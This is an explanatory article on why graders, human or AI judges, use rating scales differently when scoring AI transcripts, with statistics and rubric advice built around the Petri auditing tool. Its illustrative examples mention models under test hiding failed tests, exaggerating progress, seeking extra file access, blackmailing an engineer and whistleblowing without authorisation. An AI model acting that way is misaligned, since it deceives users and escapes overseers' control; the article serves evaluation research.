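# Reducing disagreement between graders who use a rating scale differently when scoring AI model outputs

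## What it means for graders to use a scale differently

Developers and outside testers learn much of what they know about an AI model's behaviour by grading transcripts, the written records of its conversations and tasks. A grader, who may be a person or another AI model, reads each transcript and gives it a number for some quality, such as how concerning the model's conduct was. Two graders often give the same transcript different numbers. Sometimes they disagree about what happened or how bad it was. But they may agree on both and still turn the same judgment into different numbers, which is a difference in scale use. Two teachers, for example, can agree on which essays are best even though one of them rarely gives top marks. Researchers in educational testing studied this difference in human markers long before AI models were used as graders.

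Petri, an open-source testing tool, produces such numbers. The AI developer Anthropic released it in October 2025 and later handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. One AI model, the auditor, talks with the model under test and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* reports 38 built-in dimensions, with names like "concerning" and "admirable", and on most of them a higher score is worse. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

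### From impression to number

Measurement researchers describe grading as two steps. The grader first forms an impression of how concerning the transcript is, which is a point on a continuous line, and then assigns that impression to a category. The grader's thresholds are the points on the line where one category changes to the next. A scale of 1 to 5 has four thresholds, and a scale of 1 to 10 has nine. *A latent scale model to minimize subjectivity*, a study of how people rate lawn grasses, defines a threshold as the level at which a grader is equally likely to choose either neighbouring category. For an AI judge, the two steps describe the pattern in its scores and need not correspond to anything inside the model.

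Graders mostly set their own thresholds between scores, because instructions seldom specify them. *Scorer*, a page of Safety Research's documentation for the original Petri, includes a sample power-seeking dimension that describes a 1 as no power-seeking and a 10 as active attempts to acquire power, and leaves the eight scores in between to the judge. Suppose the model under test asks for wider file access than its task needs. Two judges may find this equally worrying, yet one may score it 3 and the other 5.

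### Kinds of scale use

Severity is a grader's steady tendency to score more harshly than others on the same items. A severe grader gives higher numbers on a scale of concern, but lower numbers in essay marking, where a high number is good. For example, a severe grader might give a 4 to a transcript in which the model hides a failed test from its user, while a lenient grader gives it a 3, and their scores would differ by about as much on the rest of the batch. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) compared five judge models on the same transcripts, and OpenAI's o4-mini consistently rated them as less misaligned than the other judges did.

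The most detailed measurements come from student essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 AI models score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference scores, and the most severe averaged 189 points below. On a separate set of English essays, the average scores of two trained people who marked every essay differed by about 1 percent of the score range, while the AI graders' averages differed by 15 to 33 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates how consistent the people were relative to the AI graders, because eleven graders have more room to differ than two. But on a matched measure, the standard deviation of severity, the AI graders still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

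Spread is how widely a grader's scores range over the scale. For example, one grader might score a batch of transcripts from 1 to 5, while another ranks them in the same order but scores them from 1 to 3. A narrow spread can fall anywhere on the scale, not only in the middle. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested AI judges on pairs of model responses, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a 1 to 5 scale, one judge (Llama 70B) gave the preferred response the higher score in only 50.1 percent of pairs, and a weaker judge did so in 16.9 percent. Poor judgment presumably explains some of the failures, but many were ties, which result when a grader leaves most of the scale unused.

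Some graders avoid the ends of the scale in case a more extreme output turns up. Such a grader gives a 4 instead of a 5 to the worst transcript in the batch, in which the model blackmails an engineer. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models also avoided the extremes when they scored 597 clock drawings, a common test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. The models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. A little of this is unavoidable, since any error on a drawing that deserves a 0 makes the score too high. But image models trained on human scores faced the same limit, and the best of them came close to the human distribution.

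Other graders favour the ends of the scale. Anthropic advises against using o4-mini as the only judge in Petri, partly because the model tends to give either a 1 or a 10. Human graders also differ in which scores they favour. In *SHOE* (2026), a computer-vision study whose annotators scored similarity from 0 to 4, one annotator favoured 0, another favoured 4, and two kept mostly to the middle.

Finally, a grader's categories may have unequal widths. A grader might give a 3 to everything from a slightly misleading answer to a repeated lie, then keep 4 for a narrow band just short of sabotage. The turfgrass study estimated widths for the inner categories at seven testing sites, and the widest was nearly 70 times the narrowest. *Approximate measurement invariance in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments* (Kelcey, McGinn and Hill, 2014) describes the same effect in education, where some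 raters see two adjacent ratings as further apart than their colleagues do.

### The shift-and-stretch model

A simple equation captures the first two of these habits and approximates the third:

score = shift + stretch × perceived level + noise

Each grader has a shift, which moves all their scores up or down, and a stretch, which spreads the scores out if above 1 and squeezes them together if below 1. Noise is everything else. If two graders perceive the same level in every transcript and have no noise, their scores differ only because of shift and stretch, and anyone who knows those numbers can convert one grader's scores into the other's.

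Real graders depart from the equation in several ways. It produces continuous, unbounded numbers, whereas a grader has to pick a category and cannot go below the lowest. If a lenient grader gives a 1 to two rather different transcripts, the scores no longer show the difference between them, and no later correction can recover it. The equation also assumes evenly spaced steps. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives the example of two reviewers scoring from 0 to 1, where the first's 0.2 is equivalent to the second's 0.1 but the first's 0.3 is equivalent to the second's 0.9. A straight line through those two points would turn the first reviewer's 0.4 into 1.7, which is off the scale. Wang and Shah assume only that a grader's scores rise with the true value, along a curve of any shape. Other researchers estimate separate thresholds for each grader.

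The equation also treats shift and stretch as fixed traits of a grader, and the evidence for that is mixed. Sunkavalli looked for compression, meaning too much credit for weak essays and too little for strong ones, in four sets of English essays. It was clear in two sets, absent in a third and reversed in the fourth. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5 as a judge gave lower misalignment scores than the other judges to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini. Its scores for other companies' models were closer to the other judges' scores, so a single shift for GPT-5 would be wrong for both groups of models.

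### Disagreement that has other causes

A grader may misread a long transcript, for example by missing the one line where the model deletes a log file, or may misunderstand the dimension. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to Petri that measures one chosen behaviour at a time. The researchers compared an AI judge's scores with human labels on 40 transcripts. In the few cases that one side scored low and the other high, they found no systematic error, and traced the gaps to things like heavy technical jargon and different readings of borderline behaviour.

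Graders may also hold different values or beliefs. For example, a model under test might discover its employer falsifying safety records and write to a regulator without asking anyone. One grader gives a 5 because the model acted far outside its authority, while another gives a 1 because people were in danger. Both read the transcript correctly, and each could explain the score. Anthropic says it expects reasonable people to disagree on the definition of its broadest dimension, "misaligned behavior". Averaging or rescaling the scores to remove such a difference would lose information that whoever commissioned the grading probably wanted.

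A grader can also be inconsistent, giving the same item a different score the second time. When Anthropic had a judge score each transcript twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. Gupta and colleagues had judges score 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 often did. People are no more consistent. For *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), crowd workers rated 180 words and phrases twice, from −4 for very negative to 4 for very positive. When a worker's two ratings differed, they were 1.27 points apart on average, and ratings changed more often when more time had passed between them.

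In Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, for example, severity accounted for 16.7 percent of the variance in scores, disagreement between graders about particular essays for 14.3 percent, and changes between repeated scorings by the same grader for 7.8 percent. Most of the rest came from differences between the essays themselves. The 14.3 percent includes differences in stretch and thresholds as well as substantive disagreement.

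Scores alone cannot always distinguish these causes. Suppose a grader believes that misconduct matters less when a test is obviously staged. If every transcript in the batch comes from a staged test, that belief lowers all of the grader's scores, just as leniency would, and someone has to ask the grader to find out which is the cause.

### Ten transcripts and two graders

In a made-up example, two graders score ten transcripts, T1 to T10, for concern on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is the most concerning.

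| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 | T8 | T9 | T10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Grader B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Graders A and B agree on the scores for only T1 and T2, but they never rank two transcripts in opposite orders. Their rankings differ only where one grader ties two transcripts and the other doesn't. For instance, A gives T7 and T8 the same score, while B rates T7 worse.

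A's average is 3 and B's is 2, so A is the more severe grader, though the table doesn't show which of them is right. B's scores are also less spread out, and B never gives a 5. If we use A's scores as the measure of perceived level, the straight line that best fits B's scores is 2 + 0.65 × (A's score − 3). Rounded to whole numbers, it reproduces eight of B's ten scores. The line predicts a 3 for both exceptions, T8 and T10, but B gave T8 a 2 and T10 a 4. T8 is the transcript to reopen first, since B may have missed something in it, or A may have read too much into it.

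### What the agreement statistics measure

Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argues that people who report a single figure for "reliability" often confuse two questions: whether graders give the same score (absolute agreement), and whether one grader's scores predict the other's, even if one always scores two points lower. Rank agreement, which measures only whether graders put items in the same order, belongs with the second question. A and B have poor absolute agreement, but their scores predict each other well.

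Exact agreement is the share of items with identical scores, here 2 out of 10. It takes no account of luck. Cohen's kappa does, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out in a guide to these measures:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would match if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. A uses every category equally often, so chance agreement is 20 percent. Observed agreement is also 20 percent, so kappa is exactly 0. This doesn't mean the graders' scores are unrelated, because ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same size of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and with the usual squared weights it is 0.65.

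Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and with missing scores. If disagreement is the squared difference between two scores, the average is 1.4 between A and B and 3.68 between scores drawn at random from their combined pool, so alpha is 0.62.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. It has several versions. The absolute-agreement version counts differences in severity between graders as error and gives 0.67 here, while the consistency version ignores them and gives 0.87. If a report says only "ICC", readers can't tell whether the figure counts those differences as error.

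Rank correlation compares only the order of the items. Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), is 0.94.

Adding one point to each of B's scores makes the two averages match, and recalculating the figures then shows which ones depend on severity.

| Statistic | A and B as scored | With one point added to B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
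| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Weighted kappa (squared weights) | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The last two rows do not change, which is why a high correlation is weak evidence that two graders are interchangeable. In Sunkavalli's essay data, all 12 AI graders correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, even though the most lenient and most severe graders were 219 points apart. The same caution applies to tests on transcripts. Gupta and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.86 between their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, and human labels, but that figure alone does not establish whether the judge's 7 means the same as a person's 7. They also checked whether the judge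 and humans put transcripts in the same broad band (1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7 to 10), and found the best agreement in the top and bottom bands.

### Why it matters where the line falls

Differences in scale use matter when people use scores for more than ranking. Graders' scores often feed a rule, such as "flag everything at 4 or above". Under that rule, grader A sends T7, T8, T9 and T10 for review, while grader B sends only T10. If all ten transcripts came from one model, its estimated rate of concerning behaviour would be 40 percent based on A's scores and 10 percent based on B's.

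Automated tests often count only transcripts that score at or above a cutoff. Bloom's main figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more out of 10. When Anthropic used Petri to study whistleblowing by AI models, it counted only transcripts that the judge had scored 9 or 10. A judge that never scores above 8 would have found no cases.

A cutoff can magnify a modest difference between graders. In the clock-drawing study, GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92 percent of drawings and GPT-5.4 on 89 percent. Zhang and colleagues then treated any score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. Of the drawings that people had scored above 3, GPT-5 also scored 81 percent above 3, while GPT-5.4 did so for only 45 percent. On Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, with a pass mark of 600, the passing essays that one of the more severe AI graders failed made up 56 percent of the whole set.

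Anthropic warns that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends looking at differences between runs instead. This is sound advice as long as one judge grades everything, because the judge's shift then cancels out, although its stretch still affects the size of the differences. Suppose T1 to T5 came from one model and T6 to T10 from another. Grader A scores the second model 2.4 points worse on average, and grader B scores it 1.6 points worse. If each grader scores only one of the models, the gap is 3.0 points when A grades the second model and 1.0 when B does.

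## Measuring how much disagreement comes from scale use

When graders score different transcripts, a severe grader looks the same as a lenient one who got worse transcripts. To tell them apart, an analyst needs some transcripts that more than one grader has scored. From these shared scores, the analyst can plot how often each grader used each score, check whether the graders ranked the transcripts in the same order, and calculate how much of their disagreement comes from differences in severity and in how widely they spread their scores.

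### Collecting the overlap

Graders should score the shared transcripts separately, preferably without knowing which ones are shared. Not every grader has to score the whole set. In *Causality in Requirements Artifacts* (2021), a study of software documentation, six annotators labelled sentences. They shared about 20 percent of the data, in batches of 100, so that every pair of annotators had sentences in common.

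The shared transcripts should come from every model under test, because a judge may be more lenient towards some models than others, as GPT-5 was in Anthropic's comparison. Every score also needs a permanent record of who gave it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which analyzes how many raters and items an AI evaluation needs, notes that public datasets often omit this record. For an AI judge, the record should include the model version and the prompt.

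Using one AI judge with one prompt for every item avoids disagreement, but it hides the judge's errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that any error the judge repeats will look like a real property of the items. If the judge scores every long transcript a point too high, the data look the same as if long transcripts deserved the extra point.

### Comparing score distributions

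On the ten transcripts in the earlier example, grader A gives each score from 1 to 5 twice. Grader B gives four 1s, three 2s, two 3s, one 4 and no 5s. Since both read the same transcripts, the difference must come from the graders.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, made this comparison on SummEval, a collection of 1,700 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Haldar and Hockenmaier added scores from three open AI models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The crowd workers' scores had much the same distribution for all four qualities, which suggests that they scored their overall impression each time. The experts' and models' distributions varied by quality, but they differed widely from each other on any single quality.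 Even Qwen 3 and the DeepSeek model, which agreed with the experts much better than Llama 3.1 did, had score distributions very different from the experts'.

Haldar and Hockenmaier infer that each kind of grader has its own definition of each quality. They may be right, but graders who share a definition and set different thresholds would also produce different score distributions. Krippendorff's alpha between experts and crowd workers never rose above 0.25, but this doesn't show which explanation is correct, because alpha counts a difference in severity as disagreement. Some of the low agreement could therefore come from scale use.

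Matching distributions can mislead too, since two graders may give each score the same number of times and still rank the items in opposite orders. The next step is to compare absolute agreement with rank agreement. If graders rank items alike but give them different scores, scale use is the likely cause. A and B fit this pattern, with a kappa of 0 and a rank correlation of 0.94. The 219-point gap between Sunkavalli's essay judges also suggests a difference in scale use, since their correlations with human scores were similar. If both kinds of agreement are low, the graders either see the items differently or score them inconsistently.

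Comparing the absolute-agreement and consistency versions of the intraclass correlation is another way to measure how much disagreement comes from scale use. Koo and Li (2016) count ten forms of this statistic in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* and ask researchers to specify which one they used.

### Splitting the disagreement into parts

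The average squared difference between two graders' scores splits exactly into three parts:

mean squared difference = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × product of standard deviations × (1 − correlation)

Kobayashi and Salam (2000) proposed this split in *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components* to check simulations against measurements, but it holds for any paired numbers. The first part reflects severity and the second spread.

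The average squared difference between two graders' scores equals the square of the average difference plus the variance of the differences. That variance is the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is the product of their standard deviations and their correlation. Rearranging these terms gives the second and third parts.

For A and B, the means are 3.0 and 2.0, the standard deviations are 1.41 and 1.00, and the correlation is 0.92.

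| Part | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | (3.0 − 2.0)² | 1.00 |
| Spread | (1.41 − 1.00)² | 0.17 |
| Remainder | 2 × 1.41 × 1.00 × (1 − 0.92) | 0.23 |
| Total | | 1.40 |

Severity accounts for 71 percent of the disagreement and spread for another 12 percent. (The parts add up only if the standard deviations divide by the number of items. Many spreadsheet functions divide by one less.)

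Adding a point to each of B's scores would remove the whole severity part. Then stretching B's scores until their standard deviation matched A's would remove the spread part, but the remainder would grow from 0.23 to 0.32, because stretching would also enlarge B's departures from A's ranking.

The same quantities explain why weighted kappa is lower than the correlation. *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error* (Pandit and Schuller, 2019) describes the concordance correlation coefficient, which multiplies the ordinary correlation by a penalty for differences in mean and standard deviation. For A and B, the correlation is 0.92 and the penalty is 0.71, which gives 0.65. Weighted kappa with squared weights is also 0.65, because the two formulas are equivalent. A low weighted kappa can therefore come from a low correlation or a severe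 penalty, so both the correlation and the penalty are worth reporting.

Comparing every pair of graders is unwieldy when there are many of them, so researchers often use generalizability theory, which divides the variance in scores among items, graders, occasions and their combinations. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and AI scores on a Chinese-language exam. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in essay scores came from this kind of analysis.

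### What the remainder contains

The remainder includes misreadings, inconsistency and some scale use, as well as real differences of opinion. The scale use comes from unequal category widths and from rounding to whole numbers. Even if B had perceived every transcript exactly as A did and had always given the score that the best-fitting line predicts, rounded to a whole number, the remainder would still be 0.13, more than half of the actual 0.23.

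Some graders also see more than one score as reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates human variation into real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of having to choose a single answer. For example, two graders might both think either a 3 or a 4 would suit a transcript in which the model exaggerates its progress, and then choose differently. Asking them to mark every score they would accept would show that they agree. The distinction affects which judge a developer would choose. When Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one their method picked.

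Having each grader score the same items twice separates inconsistency from other sources of disagreement. The differences between a grader's two sets of scores contain noise from both passes, so half the mean squared difference estimates the noise in one pass. Adding the estimates for two graders gives the amount that noise contributes to their disagreement. If A repeated every score exactly and B changed one of the ten by a point, noise would account for about 0.05 of the 1.40. Removing it would lower the remainder from 0.23 to 0.16 and raise the spread part from 0.17 to 0.19, because noise had made B's scores look more varied than B's stretch alone would.

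Human graders need enough time between passes to forget their first scores. AI judges don't need a gap, but they should be run at the settings used for the real grading. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of their judges three times. When the judges decided whether a summary contradicted its source, alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Consistency also varied with the quality being scored. On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly consistent on coherence but very inconsistent on fluency, so a single consistency figure for each judge isn't enough.

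Turning off random sampling makes a judge's scores repeatable but not more accurate. Qwen 3 matched human labels on the contradiction task 79.4 percent of the time in a single run, 79.2 percent with sampling off, and 80.6 percent when Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority verdict of three runs. These percentages give equal weight to the two possible labels. Repeating runs doesn't correct for severity, because a judge that scores everything a point too low will do so in every run. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not as accurate as a second trained human's.

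### How groups of raters use safety scales

The three-part split treats the distance from 1 to 2 as equal to the distance from 4 to 5. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) avoid that assumption by comparing each score with a separate safe-or-unsafe label. They call a rater responsive if higher scores go with more severe violations, and measure this in two ways.

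*Weighted recall area* is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures. *Monotonic precision area* is based on the share of items at each score that are unsafe. It increases when this share rises from one score to the next and decreases when the share falls. It reaches 1 only if no items in the lower half of the scale are unsafe and all items in the upper half are.

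Suppose trusted reviewers label T7 to T10 unsafe. Grader A gets 1 on both measures. Grader B gets 0.92 for weighted recall, slightly less than A, because T8 shares a score of 2 with two safe transcripts. But B gets only 0.61 for monotonic precision, partly because B never gives a 5 and an unused score adds nothing to that measure.

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to two existing datasets. In the first, crowd raters scored AI-generated images and their prompts from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), while experts followed written guidelines to label each pair safe or unsafe. The researchers divided the crowd into groups by ethnicity, age and gender, and used each group's most common score. The second dataset contains 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. It has no expert labels, so the researchers compared each group with a reference drawn from the other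 groups' scores.

Measured against the expert labels, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision on the images, but their weighted recall was similar to that of other groups. On sexual content, for example, monotonic precision was 0.34 for Latinx raters and 0.45 for White raters, while weighted recall was 0.62 and 0.64, respectively. Latinx and East Asian raters separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as others did, but a step up the scale was a weaker indicator of the expert label. In the toxicity data, groups of raters who considered religion important had lower monotonic precision, and raters aged 18 to 24 scored highest on the two measures combined.

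Ordinary correlations largely missed these differences. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, followed weighted recall closely but had almost no relationship with monotonic precision in the toxicity data. In a simulation, some raters gave 0 to all but the most severe items and scored those at random from the rest of the scale, so the difference between their 2s and their 4s meant nothing. Their monotonic precision dropped sharply, but their rank correlations stayed close to those of normal raters.

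Still, a group with a low figure isn't necessarily using the scale badly. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the expert labels with a reference drawn from the other crowd groups, Black raters had the lowest figures on both measures, which had not been true with the expert labels. Their scale use hadn't changed, so the measures must partly reflect whether a group's judgments of harm match the reference. Mishra and colleagues recommend looking at the group's score distribution first, then reading the items, and they warn against using low figures to exclude anyone.

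### When AI judges agree with each other but not with people

Graders can also share a view that is wrong, or at least one that the people they stand in for don't hold. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of pair.

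| Quality | Two AI judges | Two people | An AI judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The researchers class the first two qualities as subjective. On these, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The gap was smaller for task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can check.

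The judges used a narrower range than the human raters, and their scores had 69 to 78 percent of the spread. This can't explain the low correlations, because shifting or stretching scores doesn't change their correlation. Mukherjee and colleagues also converted the judges' scores to match the human distribution, which would correct uneven thresholds too, but this barely brought them closer to the human scores. On a second dataset of medical advice, fine-tuning three open models raised their average spread from about a third of the human level to slightly above it, but their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

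Adding judges helped up to a point. The researchers projected that the average of even an unlimited number of similar judges would match the human raters less well than another person did on both subjective qualities, though the difference was small for hallucinations. On task quality, two judges were enough. The study has only one checkable quality, and its judges include GPT-4 and Grok 4, which newer models have surpassed, so the gap may be a different size today.

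It also shows how easily an unfair comparison can make a judge look better than it is. The average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. The judges' correlation on task quality rose from 0.42 to 0.52 when measured against that average, above the 0.47 between two people. A fair test leaves one person out and compares both that person and the judge with the average of the others.

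### How large an overlap to use

The number of transcripts both graders should score depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Measuring severity takes the fewest, because differences between the transcripts cancel when both graders score the same ones. Even with ten transcripts, the 95 percent interval for the gap between A and B runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 points. Sunkavalli detected four of five changes in severity between model versions by rescoring the same 20 essays, but estimated that detecting the smallest change would take about 100 essays.

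The remainder is much harder to estimate precisely. A rough 95 percent interval for the correlation between A and B runs from 0.69 to 0.98. If we hold their standard deviations fixed, the remainder could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.9, so ten transcripts are too few to show whether A and B seriously disagree beyond scale use.

Published minimum sample sizes tend to be low. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which mixes human and AI annotators, calculates that 32 items are enough for Krippendorff's alpha. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* recommends at least 30 varied items and three raters before interpreting an intraclass correlation. Samples this small can reveal a large problem, but they give wide margins of error. *Femoral fracture classification in the Swedish Fracture Register* calculated that it needed 116 fractures to get a 95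 percent interval 0.2 wide around a kappa of 0.5. With 30, the interval would be about twice as wide. *SPOT* (2025), a study of French online conversations, had three people label each of 500 comments and still got an interval from 0.75 to 0.86 around an alpha of 0.80.

Comparing several judges takes even more items. Mukherjee and colleagues had 405 items in their medical dataset and still declined to rank the judges by how well they matched people, because the uncertainty about each judge was larger than the typical difference between judges.

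*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends that at least two people annotate every item if possible. This is expensive when humans grade long transcripts, but often affordable with AI judges. More graders per item also make the final scores more reliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a single annotator's grades on a 0 to 4 scale had an alpha of 0.57, while the panel's average grades had a reliability of 0.80.

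Small overlaps are especially poor at showing how graders treat rare, serious cases. If 2 percent of transcripts deserve a 5, a random overlap of 50 has more than a one in three chance of containing none. The team then can't tell from the overlap that one grader never gives a 5. It can add transcripts that looked serious on a first pass, but it should report agreement on them separately, because a wider range of items raises the correlation even if the graders are no better. Kappa also changes with how common each answer is. On one yes-or-no question in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators said yes only 11.8 percent of the time. Kappa was 0.41, but Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.85 for the same answers.

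## Rubrics, reference examples and discussion before grading

If nobody sets thresholds in advance, graders set their own, so a team can prevent some differences in scale use before grading starts. Each step in the table should change something different.

| Step | What it should change |
|---|---|
| Describing every category | Thresholds, and with them severity and uneven category widths |
| Tying categories to a reference class or sample transcript | Severity, and reluctance to use the ends of the scale |
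| Choosing the number of categories | How many thresholds graders can disagree about, and how much detail rounding removes |
| Practising on shared items | The severity and spread of graders who are out of line with the rest |
| Discussing disagreements | Mainly misreadings and differences of interpretation, and thresholds only if graders discuss what each score means |

### Describing the categories

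Petri's sample power-seeking dimension describes only the lowest and highest scores. A 1 to 5 scale of concern could instead reserve 3 for conduct that goes beyond the task but is openly reported by the model, 4 for conduct the model hides from the user, and 5 for conduct that would seriously harm someone. Two graders who read that a model hid a failed test would then both have a reason to give it a 4. However, a trivial concealment would also get a 4 unless the description sets a minimum severity for the hidden conduct.

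Many grading instructions are unclear. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of human evaluation guidelines in language-processing research, in which 77 percent of the guidelines had at least one recurring flaw, such as an unclear rating scale or an ambiguous definition.

An experiment on an online marketplace for freelance work provides strong evidence that wording changes raters' thresholds. Garg and Johari (2019) analysed the 90-day experiment in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*. The platform added a question to the private feedback form that clients fill in after a job, and randomly assigned clients to one of six versions or to a control group with no new question. One version asked clients to rate the freelancer from 0 to 5. Another asked the same question but offered six phrases as answers: terrible, mediocre, good, great, phenomenal and best possible freelancer. Three others asked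 how the freelancer compared with others the client had hired, and the last asked how the freelancer compared with the client's expectations.

Clients gave the maximum in 80.6 percent of the numeric ratings, but in at most 35.8 percent of the ratings on any other scale. With the six phrases numbered from 0 to 5, the average was 4.59 with numbers and 3.65 with adjectives. The question was identical and the platform assigned clients at random, so the answer options must have caused the difference. Telling clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score made no detectable difference.

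The phrases were also more informative. Clients who called someone the best freelancer they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to hire that person again, compared with 1.18 times for those who gave a 5 out of 5. Ratings on the new scales did not rise overall during the 90 days, although the heaviest users' ratings rose slowly, by perhaps a full point over 100 ratings.

Each verbal scale had three positive options, one neutral and two negative, which gave clients more choice where most of their ratings fell. A team whose graders give nearly every transcript a 1 could add options at the low end of its scale, if differences there matter. But the experiment did not involve AI outputs, and clients have social reasons to be generous that graders of transcripts lack. Also, only one client rated each job, so the experiment couldn't test whether better wording makes two graders' scores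 more alike.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting parts of a rubric makes AI judges agree more. They split existing rubrics into separate criteria, found the ones on which five judges disagreed most often, and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrite them. On the news summaries in SummEval, this raised Krippendorff's alpha between the judges by 0.069, from 0.577. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect. On medical conversations and on dialogue, the gains in agreement did not reach the minimum Han and Kim had set in advance.

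The judges' agreement with human experts on SummEval did not detectably change. Han and Kim conclude that clearer wording increased consensus among the judges without bringing them closer to people. The result is less clear for scale use, because Han and Kim measured agreement by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, which would not detect a change in how severely the judges score.

### Reference classes and sample transcripts

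A reference class works better when every grader knows the same one. "Best freelancer I've hired" means something different to a client who has hired two people and a client who has hired fifty. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used a scale with common reference points in *TASTE*, where experienced researchers scored AI safety research proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 was a typical idea from a language model, and a 2 was surprisingly good for a model but weak for a person. A 3 was at the level of a research trainee, a 4 was a trainee's idea on a good day, and a 5 was worthy of a full-time, experienced researcher. The graders also read a sample proposal that would have earned a 5.

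Only 20 of the 1,071 overall scores were 5s. Either few proposals deserved a 5 or graders were reluctant to give one, and we can't tell which from the score distribution alone. A reference class can also shift over time. The typical idea from a language model improves with each generation, so a 1 given in 2026 may not mean the same as a 1 given two years later. For a similar reason, Baig and colleagues dated their sample, saying it would have deserved a 5 in December 2024.

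A rubric can also tie scores to quantities. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated 951 critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics and AI safety, about half of them written by AI models. They scored several qualities from 0 to 1. A correctness of 0.5 means half of the critique's statements are wrong, and a strength of 0.5 means the critique should halve a reader's confidence in the claims it attacks. Large disagreements about correctness often arose because someone had misjudged the proportion of wrong statements by eye, and these were usually easy to settle.

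Strength was harder to score. When two scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 differed by less than 0.3, the raters sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference, though they usually found one for the difference between 0.01 and 0.1. If the same is true of scoring transcripts, sample transcripts will help most in the middle of the scale, which rubrics like Petri's don't describe.

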